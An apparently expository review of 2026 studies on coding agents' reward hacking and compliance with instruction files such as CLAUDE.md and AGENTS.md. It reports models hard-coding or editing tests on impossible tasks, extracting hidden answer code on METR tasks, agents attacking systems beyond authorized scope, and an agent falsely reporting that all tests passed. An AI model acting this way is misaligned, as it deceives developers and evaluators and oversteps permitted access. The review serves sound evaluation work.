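Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues come closer to a straightforward comparison by adding an anti-cheating instruction to a prompt that had none. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In the coding settings, the model gets three attempts to solve a LiveCodeBench problem that includes one subtly wrong test. A solution that passes every test, including the wrong one, counts as cheating. The added instruction specifically forbids hard-coding the test cases, the likely way to cheat.

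The instruction lowered the average cheating rate across all eight settings for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. It brought cheating close to zero in a sales setting, where a model could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, but had much less effect in the coding settings.

This may be because an invalid sale is easy to recognize. A model that has written code to satisfy a wrong test may not classify the code as hard-coding, particularly if it has concluded that the test is right. If so, a developer might prevent more hard-coding by naming the document that determines what the code should do than by repeating the ban.

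Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect instructions like theirs to work less well in real use. They knew which exploit each setting offered and could forbid it by name, while someone writing an instruction file has to guess which exploits to forbid.

Their results are also a reason not to rank models by a single number. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was among the least likely to cheat across these eight settings, most of which involve no coding, but in *ImpossibleBench* it cheated more than the newer Claude models. Reasoning effort also had a small effect. All six models tested cheated more at high effort than at low, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

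#### Anthropic's impossible-task tests

Anthropic has run its own version of the comparison on successive Claude models and published the results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a chapter on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and includes prompting suggestions for Claude Code. In September 2025 Anthropic corrected the numbers for one of the chapter's tests, "Claude Code Impossible Tasks", so figures for that test quoted from the original May edition are wrong.

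Results with and without an anti-cheating prompt are available for three models from 2026. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of that model's card, and those for Claude Opus 4.7 come from an article by the technology site All Things How. Both sources are second-hand, but they give the same figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Cheating rate without the prompt | With the prompt | Relative reduction |
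|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | 17% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | 72% |

Opus 4.7 cheated exactly as often as Opus 4.6 without the anti-cheating prompt, but only a third as often with it. The newer model apparently follows the instruction better but is no less inclined to cheat without it. A written rule is therefore much more useful with Opus 4.7 than with Opus 4.6, and a team that found its rule nearly useless on the older model should test it again on the newer one.

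Anthropic may have run only 40 attempts per condition, since all the rates in the table are multiples of 2.5%. If so, the drop for Opus 4.6 was from 18 cheats to 15, which could easily be chance, while the drop for Opus 4.7, from 18 to 5, would be hard to explain that way.

Anthropic ran a similar comparison on impossible tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. According to *Reward Hacking*, the anti-cheating prompt lowered Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%. For Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. This increase may be noise too, but it's a reason not to assume that a prohibition can never make cheating more frequent.

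These results may not be comparable with those of 2025, so combining them may not show a real trend from Claude 4 onward. The matching figures for Opus 4.6 suggest that the three models in the table took the same test. There is less reason to assume that the earlier models did, and Zhong and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how it built or scored the impossible tasks in the card for Claude Opus 4.1. According to All Things How, the Opus 4.7 test also put the anti-cheating text in a system prompt, whereas CLAUDE.md arrives as a user message.

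By July 2026, with the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic no longer listed reward hacking under its own heading in the contents. Results on the subject could still appear under a broader heading, such as the review of training data. Outsiders depend on Anthropic continuing to publish the same comparison to track the effect of an anti-cheating prompt from model to model.

### Cheating by newer models

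The experiments above used tasks that were impossible by design or settings built to tempt the model, but models also cheat on tasks that have an honest solution. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that o3 and other models cheated in its tests. Zhong and colleagues cite a case from that report in which a model changed the function that measures time to trick the scoring program.

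A year later the problem had grown large enough to spoil one of METR's main measurements. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained very different answers depending on how it treated attempts that involved cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
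|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so every attempt it recorded on those tasks must have involved cheating.

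METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows, so some of these attempts broke written rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the task can change how often a model cheats, but its report doesn't compare different wordings. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

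OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, which prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the scope it was given. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time.

These figures compare two models, not two prompts, and they concern which systems an agent attacks, which is a different behavior from editing a unit test. How much a score of zero shows also depends on the number of runs, since no failures in 100 runs would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across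 settings.

Cursor has also found cheating on ordinary benchmark tasks. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an agent that Cursor built to audit how models solve SWE-bench Pro, another set of real programming issues. The agent judged that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful solutions. The bugs in such benchmarks have already been fixed, so the answer may be in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor sealed off the history and restricted internet access, the model's score dropped sharply.

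Looking up a fix defeats the purpose of the benchmark, though it isn't test tampering and a developer may welcome it in everyday work. Cursor removed the access instead of asking the model not to use it. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding tests or making them read-only where feasible.

### From 200 impossible tasks to a real repository

The percentages are easier to judge as counts. Suppose a team gave GPT-5 200 tasks like the conflicting ones from SWE-bench. The measured rates imply the following numbers of cheats:

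| Instructions | Cheating rate | Cheats in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Looser prompt with the ban | 66% | 132 |
| Strict prompt with the ban | 54% | 108 |
| Strict prompt and a way to stop | 9% | 18 |

The stricter wording prevents 24 cheats and leaves 108. Allowing for chance, it could prevent from about 10 to 38. The option to stop prevents another 90, but 18 tasks still end with a false pass, and the team doesn't know which ones.

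In ordinary work, far fewer tasks have a test that contradicts the specification. None of these experiments measured the share, so this estimate assumes one in twenty, or ten of 200 tasks. If GPT-5 cheated only on those ten, and as often as it did in the experiment, the team could expect six or seven cheats with the looser prompt, five or six with the strict one, and about one with the option to stop. The 9% rate with that option would still mean a 61% chance of at least one cheat. The actual number of cheats could be higher, since METR and Cursor found cheating on tasks that were possible, or lower, since a developer's wrong test is often easier to discuss than a deliberate contradiction.

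Models may also behave differently on artificial tasks. If two neighboring lines require the same call to return 180 and 181, a model may suspect that it is being evaluated and take more care than usual. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models wrote that they might be undergoing an evaluation only in extremely rare cases. However, a model can suspect this without writing it, and the researchers saw only part of the reasoning for most of the models.

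The placement of the instruction probably made models more likely to obey it in these experiments. The ban was in the system prompt or right next to the task, and the SWE-bench runs ended after at most 50 turns. In a repository, the same sentence might be one of many in a file that the harness loaded hours earlier. None of these studies moved the ban from the prompt into such a file, so their results don't show how much less effective it would be there.

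A team can run a similar experiment on its own repository. It leaves the rule in the instruction file, changes the expected value in one test in a copy of the project, and asks the agent to make the tests pass. It then checks both the test files and the code. The team should repeat the trial with different tests and start some runs late in a long session. If the agent behaves well in all of 20 runs, its true rate of cheating under those conditions could still be as high as about 14%.

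## Experiments on obedience to rules in repository files

In 2026 at least seven studies gave coding agents written rules and counted how often the agents broke them. They measured whether agents read a rule, whether they still followed it late in a session, what they did when it conflicted with the code or the task, and whether they obeyed prohibitions as readily as instructions to act. A ban such as "do not modify the tests" depends on all of these, but none of the studies tested that ban on its own.

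The percentages from different studies aren't comparable because the researchers counted different things. If an agent's patch follows sixty rules and breaks one, the agent scores 98% when researchers count rules followed and zero when they count patches without violations.

### Rules that an agent has to find

Many projects keep their rules for contributors in files that a harness doesn't load, such as CONTRIBUTING.md. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules in Open-Source Communities*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents look for these rules. They collected 106 issues from 49 open-source repositories with written rules about AI contributions, and asked agents to fix each issue and prepare a pull request. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and with GPT-5.5, and the open-source harness OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.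 Each completed 280 runs. A program checked whatever was directly visible in the record, such as whether a particular test had run, and a language model judged the rest.

In 347 runs, the relevant rule was outside the automatically loaded files and the agents got no reminder of it. The agents opened the policy file in 12 of these runs, so any compliance in the others came from their default behavior, which varied by model. For example, GPT-5.5 ran the checks that projects required in 92% of unaided runs, while GPT-5.3-Codex ran them in 4%.

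In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) gave agents more help by telling them in the prompt where the policy documents were and asking them to look there before starting. In a separate condition, the researchers put all of a project's rules into one local file and told the agents to read it. Their benchmark, SWE-CC, contains 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of 12 Python projects. For each rule, a language model wrote a small program that checks the agent's commands and finished work and counts the rule only when it applies. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, on 500 tasks under both conditions, for a total of 8,000 runs.

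The best combination of model and agent framework, DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands, complied with 63.8% of the applicable rules when it had to find them and 71.2% when it was given them in a single file. Across all combinations, providing the file raised compliance by an average of 8.75 percentage points.

The 63.8% mostly doesn't measure obedience, since that agent retrieved policy text in only 31.6% of its runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenHands is a clearer case. It retrieved policy text in 1% of runs and still complied with 56.3% of the rules, presumably because many of them describe ordinary good practice. With the consolidated file, which it nearly always opened, it complied with 66.8% of them, so reading the rules raised its compliance by about ten points.

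The size of the gain depended heavily on the subject of the rule. These are averages over the four models:

| Subject of the rules | mini-SWE-agent, rules in documentation | mini-SWE-agent, consolidated file | OpenHands, rules in documentation | OpenHands, consolidated file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and test style | 67.4% | 71.4% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Git and commits | 59.9% | 87.0% | 63.4% | 90.1% |
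| Language and framework style | 84.0% | 85.1% | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 15.3% | 26.6% | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Compliance with testing rules rose by only about four points. These include rules on how to name a test file or which assertion to use for a true-or-false value, so the 74.6% figure doesn't estimate how often an agent would obey a ban on editing tests.

The checking programs are the main weakness. Dang and colleagues report that 64% of the programs only approximate the rule they check, and their two reviewers accepted 87.2% of a sample of 150. Errors in the programs affect both conditions, so the gain from supplying the rules is probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

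The harness loads a root CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, so the agent does not have to find a ban written there, but it may still not follow the ban.

### One easy rule in 1,650 sessions

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured how reliably Claude Code follows a rule known to be in its context. The root CLAUDE.md contained an instruction to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, along with the explanation that an internal audit system required it. A program then checked each function the agent wrote. The study covers 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

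Without the instruction file, no agent added the comment to any of 1,669 functions. With the file, Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to roughly 60–68% of functions. The one-line instruction therefore had a large effect, but the agent still failed to follow it about a third of the time, even though it was very easy.

McMillan also varied the structure of the instruction files:

| What varied | Compliance |
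|---|---|
| Length of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule, in five steps from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md, or with AGENTS.md and two files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| No contradicting rule, or one in AGENTS.md | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. The evidence that length and contradiction don't matter is fairly strong, but position or the number of files could still have an effect of up to about six points. The results are some evidence against the idea that agents overlook a single ban in a long file, and against Anthropic's reason for recommending fewer than 200 lines. However, the experiment covered only one harness and one undemanding rule.

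The task affected compliance much more. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a button component, 71.3% when it built an analytics page and 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. Only the sidebar task consisted mainly of changing existing code. One task is not enough to show whether this lowered compliance, but such an effect would matter for a ban on test edits, which is most important when an agent works on existing code.

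Compliance also declined within sessions. The odds that a function carried the comment fell by 5.6% with each further function. At that rate, an agent that started at 67% compliance would be at 53% ten functions later. The decline was steep on the analytics page, mild on the sidebar and absent overall when the agent added a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, and the functions an agent writes late in a session may differ in kind from the early ones. The result is consistent with the hypothesis that agents follow a rule less as the conversation grows, but it doesn't establish it.

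How often agents follow a rule requiring the comment `// @tracked` doesn't show how often they follow a ban on changing expected values in tests. An agent gains nothing by leaving out the comment, so its omissions are presumably lapses, but it can make a test pass by changing an expected price from 180 to 190.

### Rules that contradict the existing code

Xu and Wu (2026) report a much higher rate in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects with outdated instruction files. For example, a file might ask for `print` while all the existing modules used logging. Each project included a feature request that required the agent to choose between the two conventions four or five times, and a script classified the choices. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol completed 320 runs, half of them with an extra sentence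 that gave the existing code priority.

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs, and in 20 it rewrote working code to match the file. Xu and Wu then restored the projects' original tests, which failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

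The extra sentence, in the developer's personal instruction file, instructed the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" where documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. With this sentence, 91.4% of choices followed the code, both agents reported the conflicts in every run, and neither rewrote existing modules.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the instruction hierarchy, because the file arrives as an instruction and the code arrives as tool output, which has less authority. This is plausible, but they never varied how the text arrived, for example by putting the same outdated rule in a file that the agent had to open itself. The agents' response to the extra sentence shows that they obey a clear tie-breaker, which they might do whatever caused their original preference.

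These agents probably obeyed more often than McMillan's partly because they were newer. The rules also differ in kind. An agent that reports progress has to use either `print` or logging, so following the file takes no extra effort and doesn't stop it from finishing. The result has limited application to a test ban, mainly because such a ban can get in the way of finishing, but also because the projects were small and artificial.

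A team that adopts the sentence should check how it affects the team's rules about tests. The sample rule for the payments repository requires an agent to report a conflict between a test and the fee document and to change neither. An agent also given Xu and Wu's sentence might treat the test as existing code and follow it instead of the fee document.

### A rule that changed what the agent built

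An agent can also follow a rule so strictly that it fails the task. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested one 278-word rules file, having published the hypotheses and analysis code in advance. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with DeepSeek worked on small web applications, each with a three-step task. Claude Code worked on 20 applications, and the other agents worked on 12 of those 20. The agents had the rules file, a neutral text of about the same length, or no file. The main experiment produced 168 valid three-step sequences, which Dhuri scored with hidden tests.

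Two rules in the file conflicted, which Dhuri hadn't planned. One required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified. The other concerned idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect, so a customer who presses "pay" twice pays once. It required the agent to reject any repeatable request without an identifying key. The tasks didn't mention such keys, and the hidden tests never sent one.

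| Agent | What it did | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Added the key requirement in six of 12 applications | 99.0% without the file, 67.7% with it |
| Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode | Followed the task | Changed by less than 2.5 percentage points |

Codex CLI had a 100% pass rate with the neutral text, so the rules caused the drop rather than the presence of a file. Its interpretation of the rules was defensible because they also included an instruction to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous.

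In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI said it had finished and passed every test, but its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. The code did pass the tests Codex had written, but those checked the behavior it had added, so they couldn't reveal that it had misunderstood the task. A ban on editing existing tests wouldn't have helped either, because the agent only needed to add new ones. If the developer had written tests from the task beforehand, the code would have failed them, revealing the problem.

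The study has several limitations. Dhuri alone built the applications, wrote the hidden tests and scored the results, and the tests reflect one reading of an ambiguous file. Each combination of agent, application and condition ran only once, apart from a few repeats. The 11 misleading reports come from only four applications, where an error in the first step carried over into later steps. Codex CLI ran its default model, GPT-6.1 Sol, instead of the one Dhuri had registered.

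Dhuri also tested three of the agents in four situations where something was off limits, with 15 runs per condition. Agents rarely tried to cross these limits, with or without the rules file, and a filter blocked the attempts it was designed to catch. In three of the situations, a script error left the filter on both in runs without a file and in runs with the rules file, so Dhuri couldn't tell whether the file alone would have changed how often agents got through.

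### Limits on which files an agent changes

A ban on test edits restricts which files an agent may change. In *SWE-Misbehavior*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents change files they have no reason to touch. Their benchmark has about 7,400 samples, in which an agent has to complete a function, move or delete code, or run or test a function. They compared each repository before and after the run and counted edits and deletions that the request didn't call for. They used a language model to judge whether the agent had done the task, and it agreed with human judges 72% of the time.

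The experiments covered three open-source harnesses (smolagents, OpenHands and Agno), each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B, and also Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The spacing of the reported percentages suggests about 1,000 runs for each of these ten pairings of harness and model.

| Task | Unrequested edits to existing files, all pairings | Unrequested edits, Claude Code | Task not done, all pairings | Task not done, Claude Code |
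|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing code | 0–3.2% | 1.0% | 1.0–70.8% | 1.0% |
| Moving or deleting code | 0–21.5% | 8.0% | 2.0–90.0% | 2.0% |
| Running or testing code | 0–30.0% | 8.5% | 0.5–98.0% | 0.5% |

Claude Code completed nearly every task but changed unrelated files in about one in twelve runs on tasks other than plain coding. It also left unrequested new files in 79% of the runs where it had to run or test code. Do and colleagues describe such files as test and drafting scripts. These figures don't separate edits to existing tests from edits to other existing files.

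Do and colleagues then added written rules to the prompt, telling agents to inspect the relevant code first and stay within the scope of the task. They tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Share of runs | smolagents, no rules | smolagents, rules | OpenHands, no rules | OpenHands, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested edits to existing files | 5.3% | 4.8% | 15.2% | 10.7% |
| Unrequested deletions | 3.3% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
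| Unrequested new files | 6.7% | 7.6% | 6.4% | 7.2% |

They conclude that agents need narrower tools because better prompts can't solve the problem. Their system, CODE-KIT, selects tools and rules for each task. It roughly halved the average rate of misbehavior in smolagents and cut it by a third in OpenHands. In OpenHands, however, the written rules alone did almost as well at preventing unwanted edits to existing files as the whole system, which left the rate at 10.1%. The agent there still had its ordinary editor and shell, so it could bypass the new tools.

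The rules were in the prompt, where an agent may follow them more reliably than in a repository file. They were general advice, and a rule that names a directory such as `tests/` could work better because it leaves less to interpret. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

### Turning rules into checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) tested whether agents follow an instruction file better when a program reports their violations. Its tool uses language models to turn each rule in AGENTS.md into a check. Some checks stop a forbidden command before it runs, and others examine the finished code. When a check fails, the agent receives an error naming the rule and can try again, for up to five rounds.

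OpenCode with GPT-5.2 attempted each of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the real issues in SWE-bench, under three conditions, for 900 runs. Its final patches contained no violations in 67.0% of cases when it had only AGENTS.md in its context, and in 88.3% with ContextCov. The remaining violations all concerned the code itself, not commands or the project's structure.

The comparison is biased toward ContextCov because the same checks supplied the feedback and graded the result. An agent that has seen the errors they report can satisfy the checks even where they implement the rule incorrectly. Human reviewers confirmed only 83% of 384 violations that the checks had flagged in the repositories' existing code. A separate reviewer, Claude Opus 4.5, found nothing to criticize in 30.1% of the patches made with ContextCov, barely more than the 29.2% made with AGENTS.md alone. Sharma argues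 that this reviewer's complaints were about other matters. Alternatively, the checks may cover only part of what the rules mean.

In the third condition, the agent received comments from that reviewer instead of check results, and the share of patches without violations fell to 50.3%. This figure should be treated with caution because the paper gives the same numbers, 151 of 300 patches without violations and 1.01 violations on average, for both the checks and the reviewer's own verdicts, which are supposed to be different measurements.

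A language model wrote the instruction files from the projects' documentation and settings, so their rules were probably easier to turn into checks than the rules in an ordinary AGENTS.md.

A check for edits under `tests/` would be simple to generate, but ContextCov deliberately interprets unclear rules strictly. For example, it would turn "Use pnpm" into a block on every other package manager. If it treated "do not modify the tests" the same way, it would also block legitimate test updates until a developer wrote the exception into the rule.

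### Orders to add a step and orders to hold back

Yang and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between types of rule. They compared rules that require an extra step, such as running checks or disclosing the use of AI, with rules that require restraint, either by refusing to contribute to a project that bans AI contributions or by leaving a particular step to a human. They tested agents under four conditions. In the first, agents had no help. In the second, an automatically loaded AGENTS.md file included a sentence reminding them to comply with the project's AI policy, and in the third, the file quoted the rule itself. In the fourth, the researchers followed up each unaided run that had broken the rule with one message that named the clause and asked the agent to correct its work. The "after feedback" rows include both the runs that complied unaided and those corrected after the message.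 The table omits the reminder condition, in which every agent disclosed AI use less often than when the file quoted the rule.

| Rule and condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the checks, unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| Run the checks, rule quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| Run the checks, after feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
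| Disclose AI use, unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Disclose AI use, rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Disclose AI use, after feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Refuse to contribute, unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuse to contribute, rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Refuse to contribute, after feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Leave a step to a human, unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
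| Leave a step to a human, after feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Quoting the disclosure rule in an always-loaded file roughly doubled compliance for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Placing rules there had no effect on whether agents followed the rule about running checks and barely affected refusal, so the failure to refuse wasn't only a failure to find the rule. Most cells have 25 to 30 runs, so a difference of one or two runs means little, and zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%. The figures for leaving a step to a human are based on nine or ten runs per agent.

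Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist those that undo it. This fits the feedback condition, where the agent had already finished a contribution and had to withdraw it. It doesn't explain why quoting the ban failed, because in that case the rule was in context before the agent had written anything.

Another explanation is that an agent can't both refuse to contribute and fix the issue as the user asked. Under OpenAI's ranking, a later request from the user takes precedence over an earlier instruction at the same level, so some of these agents may have been following their training when they put the request first. The agent's pull request also stayed in a test environment, and in ordinary use a person could still decide not to submit it.

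The other studies don't support a simple divide between rules that require an action and rules that prohibit one. In SWE-CC, the category that includes disclosing AI use had the lowest compliance, at most 31% even with the consolidated file, although disclosure is an added step. Compliance was 84–86% in the language style category, which includes prohibitions such as "Do not raise the bare Exception class". Dang and colleagues didn't sort their rules into requirements and prohibitions, so this comparison is only between categories that mix the two.

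McMillan's contradicting rule is a closer test because it prohibited comments inside functions. Agents added the `// @tracked` comment to 64.1% of functions with the prohibition in context and 63.7% without it, so the prohibition had no visible effect. But the instruction to add the comment was more specific and came with a reason, and either difference could explain the result.

In Dhuri's experiment, three of four agents built only what the task asked for, while the fourth, Codex CLI, added the extra requirement. The written limits in *SWE-Misbehavior* reduced unwanted edits but not unwanted new files.

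How much a rule interferes with the task seems to predict these results better than whether it is phrased as a command or a prohibition. Agents mostly followed a rule when it only decided between two ways of doing the work, as in Xu and Wu's projects, and almost never when it required them to abandon the work. Forgetting explains some of the failures between these extremes, since leaving out a `// @tracked` comment or a disclosure doesn't help an agent finish.

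By this account, a ban on test edits should work quite differently in the shop example depending on whether the error is in the code or the test. If the price function is wrong and the agent can repair it, the agent can finish the task without editing the test, so the near-zero refusal rates don't apply. If the test is wrong because someone typed 108 instead of 180, an agent that obeys has to stop with a failing test. This is much closer to refusing the task, so the agent has more reason to edit the test or hard-code the answer.

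A rule can give agents less reason to continue by counting "report the test and stop" as a finished job, but it is uncertain whether this works from an instruction file. In Yang and colleagues' study, agents left the reserved step to a human in only three of 37 runs after feedback, but they had already done the step themselves before receiving it. McMillan saw some agents stop on their own. Claude Opus 4.7 replied with a clarifying question instead of code in 38 of 150 sessions, although it ran in a newer version of Claude Code than the other models, which may have contributed.

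## Experiments on whether instruction files improve the work

An agent that follows its instruction file may still write no better code than an agent without one. Several research teams tested this in 2026 by giving agents the same tasks with and without a file and scoring the results with hidden tests. Most found no reliable change in the number of tasks solved, although the files changed how the agents worked.

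### The same tasks with and without a file

The largest comparison is *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories have no instruction files, and 138 from a new benchmark, CTXBENCH, built from 12 lesser-known Python repositories with developer-written instruction files. It tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent attempted every task once with no instruction file and once with a file that an agent had written using its vendor's recommended command. On CTXBENCH, each agent also attempted every task once with the developers' file.

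These are the shares of CTXBENCH tasks solved:

| Model | No file | Agent-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The average was 2.4 percentage points higher with developer-written files. If the files had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five (p = 0.21). The plausible range for the true effect, calculated from that p-value, runs from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six. Agent-written files made no significant difference on either benchmark, but results were significantly worse with them than with the developers' files (p = 0.038).

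Agent-written files raised the cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developer-written files raised it by about 19%. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise against agent-written files for now and recommend that developers limit theirs to requirements an agent can't find in the existing documentation.

Even when the average effect is near zero, a particular agent can do much worse, as in Dhuri's experiment, where the hidden-test score of one of the four agents fell by about a third.

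### Why more testing may not solve more tasks

The agents in this study responded to the files. They ran more tests, searched more and read more of the code when they had one. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. GPT-5.2 also used about 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files, which suggests the extra instructions made the work harder.

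The instruction files contained useful information, but the agents could usually find it elsewhere. Eight of the 12 developer-written files included an overview of the codebase, but agents with a file took at least as many steps as agents without one to reach the code that needed changing. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the repositories' other documentation, the agent-written files raised success by 2.7% on average.

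The researchers also removed the section on testing from agent-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Its cost fell by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench Lite. The success rate went from 68.1% to 66.7% on CTXBENCH and from 54.4% to 57.7% on SWE-bench Lite, but neither change was significant. The testing instructions therefore accounted for much of the extra cost and had no measurable benefit.

Running more tests can help only if the results lead the agent to make a fix it would otherwise have missed. If the code is already right, another test run confirms it. If the problem is too hard for the model, a failing test shows that the code is wrong but may not help the model fix it.

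*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports pilot runs of Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues. Claude Code always solved 47% of the tasks and never solved 27%, so a file could easily change the outcome on only about a quarter of them. If extra testing turned failure into success on one in ten of those, overall success would rise by less than three points, which a study with a few hundred tasks could easily miss.

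The scoring also limits what these experiments can show. Hidden tests check what the code does, so following a rule about naming or documentation can't raise the score. The tasks in CTXBENCH are also unusually well described, because a language model that had seen the correct fix rewrote each description. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench Lite descriptions the same way, success rose by about 15 points, far more than with any instruction file. A developer who doesn't yet know the fix couldn't write quite such a helpful description, but a clearer request may still help more than a longer AGENTS.md.

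### What an equivalence test adds

A finding of "no significant difference" can mean that the file has little effect or that the study is too small to detect the effect it has. An equivalence test helps distinguish these cases. The researcher assumes that the effect is at least as large as some margin, such as ten points, and tests whether the data rule that out by checking whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within the margin. Intervals of −3 to +7 points and −20 to +24 points both include zero, but only the first would pass with a ten-point margin.

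Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, used this approach on merged pull requests from three Python repositories. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, with each task run three times under each of three conditions. In the always-loaded condition, the harness put the full AGENTS.md in Claude's system prompt or at the start of Codex's prompt. In the selective condition, the agent received a hint to consult a folder of topic files and could choose which to open. In the third condition, the agent had neither AGENTS.md nor the topic files.

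| Condition | Claude Code, runs passed | Codex, runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| Always loaded | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Selective | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

The equivalence tests put every difference between conditions below ten points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex. But Khatri's simulation shows that a study of this size would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and that detecting ten points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The intervals are narrow mainly because most tasks passed every time or failed every time, whatever the condition. A sample with more borderline tasks could produce a different result, so Khatri calls the bounds descriptive and doesn't claim to have proved equivalence.

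The selective condition changed both how the text reached the agent and how much text was available. For two of the repositories, the topic files held roughly 10 and 18 times as many words as AGENTS.md, but the additional information didn't produce more passes.

Khatri then examined runs that had failed only one to four hidden tests, where one more fact might have been enough to pass. In one, the agent already knew the rule it had to implement but connected the check incorrectly. In another, it renewed an expired login token after a request failed, when the task required renewing it beforehand. He reran these two tasks with both agents, and the real AGENTS.md never turned a failing task into a passing one. Claude Code passed the token task in two of three runs without a file, one of three with AGENTS.md and none with the topic files. Three runs are too few to show that the text did harm,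 but the results show no sign of a benefit.

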